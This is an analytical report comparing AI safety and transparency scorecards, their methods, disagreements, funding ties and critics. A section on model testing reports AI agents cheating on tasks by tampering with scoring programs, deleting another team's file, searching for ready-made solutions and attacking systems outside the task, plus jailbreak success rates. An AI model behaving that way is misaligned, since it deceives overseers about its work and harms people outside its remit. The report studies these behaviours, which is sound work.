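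Usage data is a similar case. Wan and colleagues give a company credit for information it lacks if it admits this and identifies who has the information. Writer scored 5 out of 5 on usage data and IBM scored 4, though both had told the team they knew little about how much customers used their models or for what. Anthropic, which had published findings from a million conversations, scored 3. The rule is reasonable for each indicator, since no company can disclose what it does not know. But someone comparing the totals would wrongly conclude that the public knows more about how people use Writer's models than about how they use Claude.

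Within weeks of the Index's first edition, the open-source research group EleutherAI published the best-known criticism of it, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023). They argued that the Index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. They called it a "mostly pay-to-win game" in which a large company could hire staff to write something about every item without revealing anything useful. They also objected to treating discussion of possible harms as transparency, arguing that a gun company does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries.

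The critics had a stake in the argument because they or their institutions had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open research model that they thought the Index had scored unfairly. But they had a striking example in GPT-4, which received half the points for methods and basic facts about the model even though OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it was made. The Index's designers had acknowledged in 2023 that companies can game transparency.

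The pamphlet comparison is weaker for system cards. Readers learn little about a particular model from general warnings about bioweapons, but they learn more from the results of a test on that model, which outsiders often can't get any other way. The objection works against a company that lists possible risks, which is enough to earn one of the five risk points, but it works much less well against a company that publishes its test results.

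The 2025 edition partly addresses the complaint about boilerplate by making points harder to earn with empty text. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for an incomplete description of what its model could do, even one as vague as "text generation." It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for, and it has to release the code and prompts to get credit for a reproducible test.

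Another change may have the opposite effect. The team now gives companies an example of a satisfactory answer for every indicator, and almost every disclosure in IBM's report copies the example's format. This makes answers easier to compare, but a company writing to the checklist would do the same. IBM's score reflects more than formatting, because it was the only company to open its training data to outsiders, but another company that copies the format might disclose less.

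Mamirov and colleagues give three replies to the worry that companies will write to raise their scores. The first is that vague text earns less than detailed text. This improves on a yes-or-no count, provided that language models can tell a detailed account from a long and confident one, which nobody has tested here. The second is that three models judge the quality of each disclosure. That helps when one model makes a mistake the others don't, but all three could overrate well-written padding.

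Their third reply is that comparisons with other companies, or with the same company's earlier cards, will expose selective disclosure. A person who reads the documents might notice it, but someone comparing scores would see only that the company had improved. The Atlas also has a live dashboard that shows each provider where it is losing points. Each run costs six cents, so a company could revise its card and rescore it until the labels changed.

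The value of a disclosure also depends on who needs it. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should first decide who will read a report and what decision it will inform. A hospital choosing a model may care a lot about hallucinations and training data, while a biosecurity official needs details of the biological tests. Both could use the item-by-item results, but the total score is a poor guide for either because it mixes the items they need with dozens they don't.

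## Why the scorecards rank the same developers differently

In December 2025, xAI scored 14 out of 100 on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a D on the AI Safety Index and about 80% on the AI Transparency Atlas. The table compares xAI with four other large developers, using editions from the second half of 2025. The ranks in parentheses cover only these five companies.

| | AI Lab Watch, July | SaferAI, July | AI Safety Index, December | Foundation Model Transparency Index, December | AI Transparency Atlas, December |
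|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% (1st) | 35% (1st) | 2.67 (1st) | 46 (1st) | about 80% |
| OpenAI | 17% (3rd) | 33% (2nd) | 2.31 (2nd) | 35 (3rd) | not named among the leaders |
| Google | 21% (2nd) | 20% (4th) | 2.08 (3rd) | 41 (2nd) | not named among the leaders |
| Meta | 5% (4th) | 22% (3rd) | 1.10 (5th) | 31 (4th) | about 80%, in one caption |
| xAI | 3% (5th) | 18% (5th) | 1.17 (4th) | 14 (5th) | about 80% |

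Anthropic leads on the first four scorecards, and xAI comes last or second to last. The order of OpenAI, Google and Meta varies from one scorecard to the next. The scorecards' dates explain little of this variation, because the Future of Life Institute ranked the five companies in the same order in July 2025 as in December.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors see similar disagreement among ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies and traced the disagreement to three causes. Agencies differ in scope when they rate different things, such as when one considers lobbying and another ignores it. They differ in measurement when they use different evidence for the same thing, such as staff turnover or the number of lawsuits for labor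 practices. They differ in weight when they disagree about how much each thing should count.

To separate the causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated the weight each agency gave each category. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. The agencies would therefore still disagree almost as much if they all used the same weights.

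The correlation between two ESG (environmental, social and governance) agencies' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The correlation for credit ratings is 0.99. Credit agencies all estimate the probability that a borrower will default, and they work from financial reports that follow mature standards. ESG agencies don't share a definition of what they are measuring, and companies have a lot of freedom over what they report. Both problems also affect AI scorecards.

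The percentages probably don't carry over to AI, and they depend on how broadly someone defines a category. Berg and colleagues point out that if only identical indicators counted as measuring the same thing, all of the disagreement would be about scope. AI scorecards seem to differ in scope more than ESG ratings do, since SaferAI's scorers read only safety frameworks and the Atlas mostly covers descriptions of particular models. The same three causes still help explain why a company's rank changes from one scorecard to another.

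### xAI near the top and near the bottom

xAI scores high on the Atlas largely because the Atlas has no items on company governance, whistleblowers or plans for controlling very advanced AI. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI a D for Governance and Accountability and an F for Existential Safety. xAI's best grade, a C, was for Information Sharing, the domain most similar to the Atlas.

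The Atlas's list also happens to fit xAI's card. Mamirov and colleagues describe the Grok 4.1 card as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attacks, dangerous uses, and openness about data and training. The items that best match these subjects carry 34% of the total weight. Basic facts about the model, its inputs and outputs, and its intended use carry another 31%, so a card that covered only these two groups well could score 65%. Red-teaming results carry 1%, and no item specifically covers testing by outsiders, the subject of half the indicators in the AI Safety Index's Risk Assessment domain.

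Both scorecards cover what xAI disclosed about dangerous capabilities, but they measure it differently. The Atlas uses language models to check whether the information is specific and substantive, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judge whether the testing was adequate. In July 2026 the institute objected that xAI had no data on automated AI research and no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. The Atlas could still give full credit for a clear description of a threshold, even if breaching it had no consequences.

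The two ratings at first used different cards. xAI published the Grok 4.1 card nine days after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its December edition, so that edition graded Grok 4. But when the institute used the newer card in July 2026, it lowered xAI's grade for Risk Assessment from D to D-.

No weighting of the six domains in December's AI Safety Index would have put xAI ahead of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. xAI's grades were lower than Anthropic's and OpenAI's in every domain. They were also lower than Google DeepMind's in five domains and equal in the sixth, Information Sharing.

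xAI's 14 points from Stanford are harder to reconcile with its Atlas rating, because both ratings count disclosures. Scope again explains part of the gap, since most of Stanford's indicators cover subjects outside a system card. Stanford also graded an older model, Grok 3. Yet xAI earned none of Stanford's ten points for risks and mitigations, the subjects closest to the Atlas's safety sections. The newer card may have been much better, or the Atlas's automatic labels may have overstated what it disclosed. Only comparing those labels with human scores for the same card could settle this.

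### Meta above Google DeepMind

In July 2025 Meta overtook Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings, as Semafor reported, but DeepMind was well ahead of Meta on AI Lab Watch, the AI Safety Index and Stanford's index.

The scorecards rank developers differently mainly because they cover different things. In the July 2025 version of AI Lab Watch (2025), DeepMind led Meta by 16.4 points. Risk assessment, where Meta scored 1%, accounted for 7.6 of those points, and safety research for another 3.9. SaferAI gives companies credit only for what their frameworks commit them to, not for research papers or tests they have already run.

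Scorecards also rank developers differently because they measure the same kind of document differently. For safety frameworks alone, the AI Safety Index's reviewers put DeepMind ahead of Meta in December 2025, C+ to D+, and again in July 2026, C to C-. SaferAI's revised study, which covers the update DeepMind made to its framework after SaferAI's July ratings, still has Meta ahead, 21% to 20%.

The Future of Life Institute's comments on Meta suggest why the rankings differ. In December the institute credited Meta with the only "outcome-based thresholds," which define danger by the harm a model could lead to. But it also found that Meta had set its trigger for safeguards too high and had not made clear who would decide. Under SaferAI's method, a clear threshold can earn points even if it is too high, but a reviewer who has to give the whole framework one letter grade can decide that this flaw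 outweighs the clarity.

Different weights could also have reversed SaferAI's ranking of Meta and DeepMind, because the two were almost tied. In the revised study, DeepMind leads by 7 points on risk treatment, while Meta leads by 6 on risk analysis and evaluation, 4 on governance and 1 on risk identification. Each dimension counts for 25% of the total. If risk treatment counted for 35% and the other three split the rest equally, DeepMind would lead by less than a tenth of a point. That change would not narrow the large gap between them on AI Lab Watch.

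### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI ranks above DeepMind on SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index, but below it on AI Lab Watch and Stanford's index. The component scores help explain the split, because OpenAI does better on the parts closest to system cards, even on the two scorecards where it ranks lower overall. In December 2025, the AI Safety Index's reviewers gave OpenAI a B for Risk Assessment and DeepMind a C+.

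DeepMind's advantages are mostly in safety research and planning on AI Lab Watch. Google scored ten points higher than OpenAI on the 90 Stanford indicators that don't concern risks or mitigations.

Weighting matters most in the comparison between DeepMind and OpenAI, since a heavier weight on the categories closest to system cards would have erased DeepMind's lead on AI Lab Watch. Small updates to the scores also mattered. By the time Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, OpenAI's score for misuse prevention had risen from 5% to 9% and its score for risk assessment from 32% to 34%. These changes added about one point to OpenAI's total, and DeepMind's lead shrank from 3.6 points to about 2.

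In the revised study, OpenAI leads DeepMind on all four of SaferAI's dimensions, so changing their weights would not put DeepMind ahead. Governance accounts for 6 of the 13 points between the companies. The governance gap reflects what the companies have promised in writing, such as who will make decisions, and a reader who mostly cares about safety research could reasonably ignore it.

Differences in scope and measurement can combine to change how developers rank, as they do for research. AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 56% and OpenAI 37% for boosting safety research. The Future of Life Institute uses some of AI Lab Watch's data on research, but its reviewers give a single grade that also covers long-term strategy, controls on models used inside the company and support for outside researchers. DeepMind and OpenAI both got a D for that domain in December 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI got a D+ and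 DeepMind got a D.

### Does one good impression raise every score?

Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. An agency that scored a company well in one category was more likely to score it well in others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, even after accounting for the company and category being rated. An agency's overall view of a company seemed to influence how it scored each category.

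AI scorecards could easily have a halo effect too, because the same few people often score everything. Anthropic led five of the six domains in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. Its practices may really be better in all five, or reviewers who admired its system cards may have graded it more generously in other domains. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing each reviewer's grades. SaferAI's results show less sign of a halo around Anthropic, since OpenAI beat it on risk identification and on risk analysis and evaluation.

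### How closely do the rankings agree?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It equals 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's places in the two rankings, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. With five companies, the formula simplifies to 1 − Σd² ÷ 20.

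OpenAI and Google swap places between the December 2025 AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch, and so do Meta and xAI. Each of these four companies' ranks differs by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 0.8. Between the same edition of the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's July ratings, Meta's rank differs by two places and Google's and xAI's by one each, so the squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the correlation is 0.7. AI Lab Watch and Stanford's index put the five companies in the same order, so their correlation is 1, even though they rate very different things.

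With only five companies, these correlations are weak evidence of agreement. A random ranking would produce a correlation of at least 0.8 about 7% of the time and at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. Much of the apparent agreement also comes from Anthropic. Without it, the two correlations fall to 0.6 and 0.4, and a random ranking of four companies would reach at least 0.4 about 38% of the time.

A small change in one score can also change the correlations a lot. xAI scored only 0.07 points higher than Meta in the December AI Safety Index. If Meta had been ahead, as it was by July 2026, both correlations would have been 0.9.

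Berg and colleagues correlated the agencies' scores, not their ranks. The same calculation here gives a correlation of 0.96 between the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch, and 0.81 between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI. Both figures are higher than for any pair of ESG agencies, but they don't show that AI scorecards are more reliable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published far more about safety than Meta and xAI, and almost any scoring method would reflect that difference. The scorecards also share some of their data, so they aren't fully independent.

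### Tests of the models themselves

A model's behavior is evidence that does not depend on what its developer chose to write. On December 1, 2026, two projects launched that run the same tests on many companies' models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, including one on reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

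Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
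| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

If companies are ranked by their best model, the order is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The July 2026 AI Safety Index has the same order, except that it puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. If companies are ranked by their worst model, Google falls below xAI.

Google's models therefore differ from each other far more than Google's best model differs from OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The margins of error are wide. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly luck, but luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The AI Safety Index gives Google DeepMind one overall grade, a C, and assesses its testing mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A customer choosing between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash could not learn from that grade which one is more likely to cheat.

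The ranking also changes with the behavior that Gray Swan tests. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection. But in tests of safeguards against biological misuse, a single jailbreak attempt succeeded 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 2.9% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Even two tests of cheating can rank companies differently. OpenAI did better than Anthropic on Gray Swan's test but worse on UK AISI's cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高*, gives the figures for the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, compared with 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for its Claude Mythos Preview.

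This is not necessarily a contradiction. UK AISI tested earlier models on hacking challenges, and counted actions such as searching the internet for a ready-made solution or attacking systems outside the task. Gray Swan's scenarios involve more ordinary work. UK AISI's results include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the models that the AI Safety Index graded that month, and rank their developers in the same order as the Index did. But the two models differed by only 2.3 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance.

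The other project launched on December 1 is a safety index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score for how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The score gives more weight to refusals, but it combines both rates, so a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything. Four of the five evaluations are public, and the fifth tests whether a model still refuses when a user tries common tricks to get around its refusals.

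Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or child abuse. It left out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgment or context. A model could score very well on the index and still cheat often on Gray Swan's tests, because refusing to help build a weapon has little to do with finishing a programming task honestly.

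Artificial Analysis also tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs models with downloadable weights on its own computers, without separate safety filters. This is a reasonable way to imitate what a determined attacker could do with each model. However, a closed model's score may partly reflect its developer's filters, while an open model's score depends only on the model itself.

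Neither project can replace the scorecards' evidence about how a company behaves before release. OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's test, but that has no bearing on the AI Safety Index reviewers' complaint that OpenAI's staff had been using GPT-5.5 widely before outside testers finished checking it.

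## Who runs and funds the scorecards, and whether they are neutral

Anthropic comes first on AI Lab Watch, in SaferAI's ratings and in every edition of the AI Safety Index. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three groups were independent, because they share data and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn has links to all three and to Anthropic.

### Jaan Tallinn's roles

Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute and is one of its five directors. According to SCAI's undated profile *Jaan Tallinn*, he is also on the board of the Center for AI Safety and used to be an investor director of DeepMind. The center is a San Francisco nonprofit whose benchmarks the institute uses in the Index. In May 2021 Tallinn led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic (Anthropic, 2021).

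Tallinn also gives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which evaluates applications and recommends grants to donors. In 2025 the fund recommended $371,000 of his money for AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman had launched a year earlier with no funding. It recommended $214,000 for SaferAI in 2022, $95,000 in 2024 and $200,000 in 2025, plus a matching pledge of $111,000. Since 2023 it has recommended about $7.6 million for the Center for AI Safety and its sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, not counting matching pledges. Independent assessors make these recommendations, though the donors' priorities guide them.

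An investor in Anthropic could gain if the company gets good grades. The institute explains Tallinn's role on its finance page but doesn't mention his investment there. It should, because although he may have sold his shares since 2021, even 0.1% of Anthropic would have been worth $1.5 billion when the company went public in November 2026.

There is no evidence that Tallinn influenced a grade, and there is some evidence that his connections do not protect Anthropic, since the Center for AI Safety organized a public statement against the company the day before its shares began trading. A shared outlook is a more likely source of bias than a shared investor. The people behind all three scorecards regard catastrophe from advanced AI as a central danger, so they probably look for similar things and credit companies that take that danger seriously.

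SaferAI has a more direct tie to a company it rates. It helped G42 write the safety framework that it later ranked third out of twelve.

### The Future of Life Institute's money and aims

The Future of Life Institute says in *Finances* that it accepts no donations from AI companies or governments. Most of its financial security comes from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts the gift at $665.8 million. Part of it serves as an endowment, which the institute says in *Frequently asked questions* guarantees its independence. The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than half of it on grants to other charities.

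Both the institute and Buterin say he has no role in its decisions, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, funded the institute's first grant program. This does not appear to have helped xAI, which failed the July 2026 Index.

The institute is financially independent but not neutral about policy. It campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" and called for binding safety standards. Sabina Nong, who led evidence collection for the Index, told Krishan that corporate self-governance was inadequate.

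These aims affect what the institute measures. Two of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable.

The first of these indicators is easier to defend because the institute publishes the survey answers, so a company that replies gives the public more information. Endorsing a ban adds no information about a company's models. A company could publish everything it knows about them and still think a ban was a bad idea.

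A third indicator is whether company leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Leaders who sincerely think these risks are small could lose credit for saying so. The institute criticizes Mistral's leaders for downplaying the risks, which is fair only if the institute is right about how large the risks are.

For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute counted individual signatures on the Superintelligence Statement. Its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but no leaders of those companies. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, had signed. Nobody had signed from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

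The effect on the grades is probably small. Suppose every reviewer gives the ten indicators equal weight. The domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so raising a company from an F to an A on one indicator would add

4.0 × (1 ÷ 10) × (1 ÷ 6) = 0.07 points

This could have kept OpenAI's overall grade at C+, which it missed by 0.02 points in July 2026. But even two such indicators would add only 0.13 points, and Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38. Reviewers can also ignore an indicator. Z.ai had returned the survey and its chief executive had signed, yet it got the same D for Information Sharing as xAI and Alibaba Cloud, which had done neither.

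### The reviewers

The institute's main defense is that outsiders set the grades. It says it chose them for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest," and none of their published biographies mentions a job at a graded company. These were the reviewers for July 2026:

| Reviewer | Main affiliations |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley; director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
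| Robert Trager | Director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Sharon Li | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| Tegan Maharaj | HEC Montréal; Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec |
| David Krueger | University of Montreal; Mila; founder of the nonprofit Evitable |
| Yi Zeng | Renmin University of China; dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance |
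| Sneha Revanur | Founder and president of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation |

The institute does not define a conflict of interest in its account of how it chose the panel. Some reviewers work for organizations that Tallinn has supported. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 of his money for Encode and $311,000 for the Oxford Martin initiative in 2025, and $4 million for Mila in 2024. InfluenceWatch lists Russell's center among the institute's key collaborators. These ties are distant, especially at an organization as large as Mila, and experts without them may be hard to find in a field as small as AI safety. But the institute could list the ties beside the reviewers' biographies.

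Some reviewers also have public positions on questions that the Index covers. Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which the Center for AI Safety published in 2023. Revanur campaigns for AI laws, and one indicator concerns how companies have tried to influence such laws. (Reviewers do not grade every domain, so Revanur may not have graded that one.)

The institute also points out that its staff apply the same search methods to every company and that it publishes the grading sheets they prepare. This is a good defense against the charge that the staff chose evidence to suit the institute's campaigns, because anyone can check the sheets for omissions. It is a weaker defense of the grades, because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the campaigners on the panel grade differently from the others.

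### Evidence that the scorecards share

The institute openly credits other groups for much of its material:

| Group | What the institute uses | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Its indicators and underlying evidence on safety frameworks | Safety Frameworks |
| AI Lab Watch | Its list of companies' technical safety research | Existential Safety |
| Center for AI Safety | Its safety benchmarks | Current Harms |
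| Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | Two sets of HELM safety benchmarks | Current Harms |
| The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to report risks | Support for research on whistleblowing policies | Governance and Accountability |

The institute's staff add to some of this material. For example, they extended the AI Lab Watch list with newer research and with companies that Stein-Perlman hadn't covered.

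If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, the indicators that draw on the first three groups would make up about 23% of the overall score. None of them is in Risk Assessment, the domain closest to system cards.

Agreement between scorecards is less informative when they can share a mistake. Suppose each scorecard gives a company its true score plus an error, the errors are about the same size, and the errors of any two scorecards have a correlation of r. Averaging n scorecards is then only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

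n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three scorecards are as informative as three independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated, but only as informative as 1.5 if the correlation between each pair's errors is 0.5. Nobody knows the correlation for AI scorecards, but it is probably above 0 because they share evidence.

The institute's partial answer is that it borrows evidence but leaves all the scoring to its own panel. The panel does seem to use its own judgment, since it ranks Google DeepMind's safety framework above Meta's and SaferAI does the reverse. But if SaferAI's researchers missed or misread a passage, the panel can't correct the error unless a reviewer checks the original framework.

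Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses its own 100 indicators and its own evidence, and it also ranks Anthropic above OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. This independence makes it better confirmation of Anthropic's lead than the agreement between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI. However, the index does not measure safety, so it confirms only that Anthropic discloses more.

Even raters with different donors and methods could all give a company too much credit if it exaggerated its testing in a system card.

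### How developers respond

Some raters let developers respond before releasing scores, as with Stanford's index and the STREAM grades for three system cards. This helps raters correct mistakes, but raters who rely on companies' cooperation may be reluctant to antagonize them.

Four companies did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for the July 2026 edition. They cannot easily complain that reviewers overlooked something, although their reasons for not answering may have been unrelated to safety.

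Google DeepMind objected to SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, saying SaferAI had not considered all of DeepMind's safety work. Other companies have disputed facts that affect their grades. The institute notes US allegations that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have supported China's military, and reports that Z.ai and Alibaba deny them.

The reviewers held Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" against it, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed about 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision. Nong objected to this kind of defense in her interview with Krishan. She said Anthropic's red lines restrict certain uses of its models but not bad outcomes, so even a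 fatal mistake by the model might not violate them.

### Do the raters care too much about catastrophe?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic's safety policy has always focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports her view. She was criticizing the company, not a scorecard, but if she is right, a rater who rewards Anthropic for a detailed policy on catastrophic risks is rewarding the wrong priorities.

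This objection applies most to AI Lab Watch, because Stein-Perlman built it specifically around extreme risks. The AI Safety Index has a separate domain for current harms, but one of the institute's reviewers called it "not a fully representative assessment." The institute agrees that the domain probably understates the harm, because it relies largely on benchmarks and documented incidents, which miss problems such as damage to education and people's growing dependence on AI for thinking. Another reviewer called the companies' narrow focus on certain dangerous capabilities "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)."

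Anthropic would stay in first place if current harms counted for more, since it also leads that domain, but the order lower down could change. Meta is well ahead of Z.ai overall but has a D- for Current Harms, while Z.ai has a C-. Z.ai would overtake Meta if the domain's share of the total rose from 17% to somewhere between 38% and 49%. The range is wide because the institute publishes only letter grades for domains. A reader who cares mostly about harm to today's users could reasonably choose a weight that high.

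### First place and "not a safe AI company"

Other critics think that a high rank gives a company credit it hasn't earned. One of the institute's reviewers warned of "safety-washing," in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks. News stories can have the same effect. Independent experts gave Anthropic a C+ in the July 2026 Index, and Krishan's article about the Index, though highly critical of the company, opens by saying that these experts consider it the safest AI company in the world.

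On November 18, four months after that edition, Tegmark signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." They accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges," and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

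*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The unusually broad coalition included safety researchers, AI ethicists, supporters of open-source AI and people who want AI built as fast as possible, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). Some signatories had competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs River AI.

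The charge about weakened pledges has a solid basis, since Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. But the word "quietly" is unfair, because the company explained the change at length.

Tegmark's signature is consistent with the ranking. Anthropic came first by scoring higher than the other eight companies, with 2.66 to OpenAI's 2.28, but being safe means meeting some standard that doesn't depend on competitors. If a safe company needs at least a B, or 3.0, none of the nine is safe.

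The institute had reached a similar conclusion in July, when it wrote that even the strongest companies "remain far from meeting adequate safety expectations." Anthropic received a D+ for Existential Safety. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement," which is also the statement's main accusation.

A company with better safety practices can pose a greater danger if its models are much more capable. Suppose one company's models could cause 100 units of harm and its safeguards prevent 90% of it, while a competitor's weaker models could cause 5 units and it has no safeguards. The first company deserves the higher grade for its practices, but its models could still cause 10 units of harm, twice as much as its competitor's. In July, DeepSeek got an F, although none of its models were among the ten most capable when the institute chose which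 companies to grade.

The statement is more of a problem for the institute's next edition. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, and its head of government affairs, Jason Van Beek, also signed. So did Krueger, who was on the July panel, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a former reviewer. Anthropic still ranked first in July despite their views. But the institute's staff will now choose the indicators and summarize the evidence used to grade a company that their leaders have publicly called unsafe. If Anthropic's grade falls, readers will have good reason to ask for the individual reviewers' grades.
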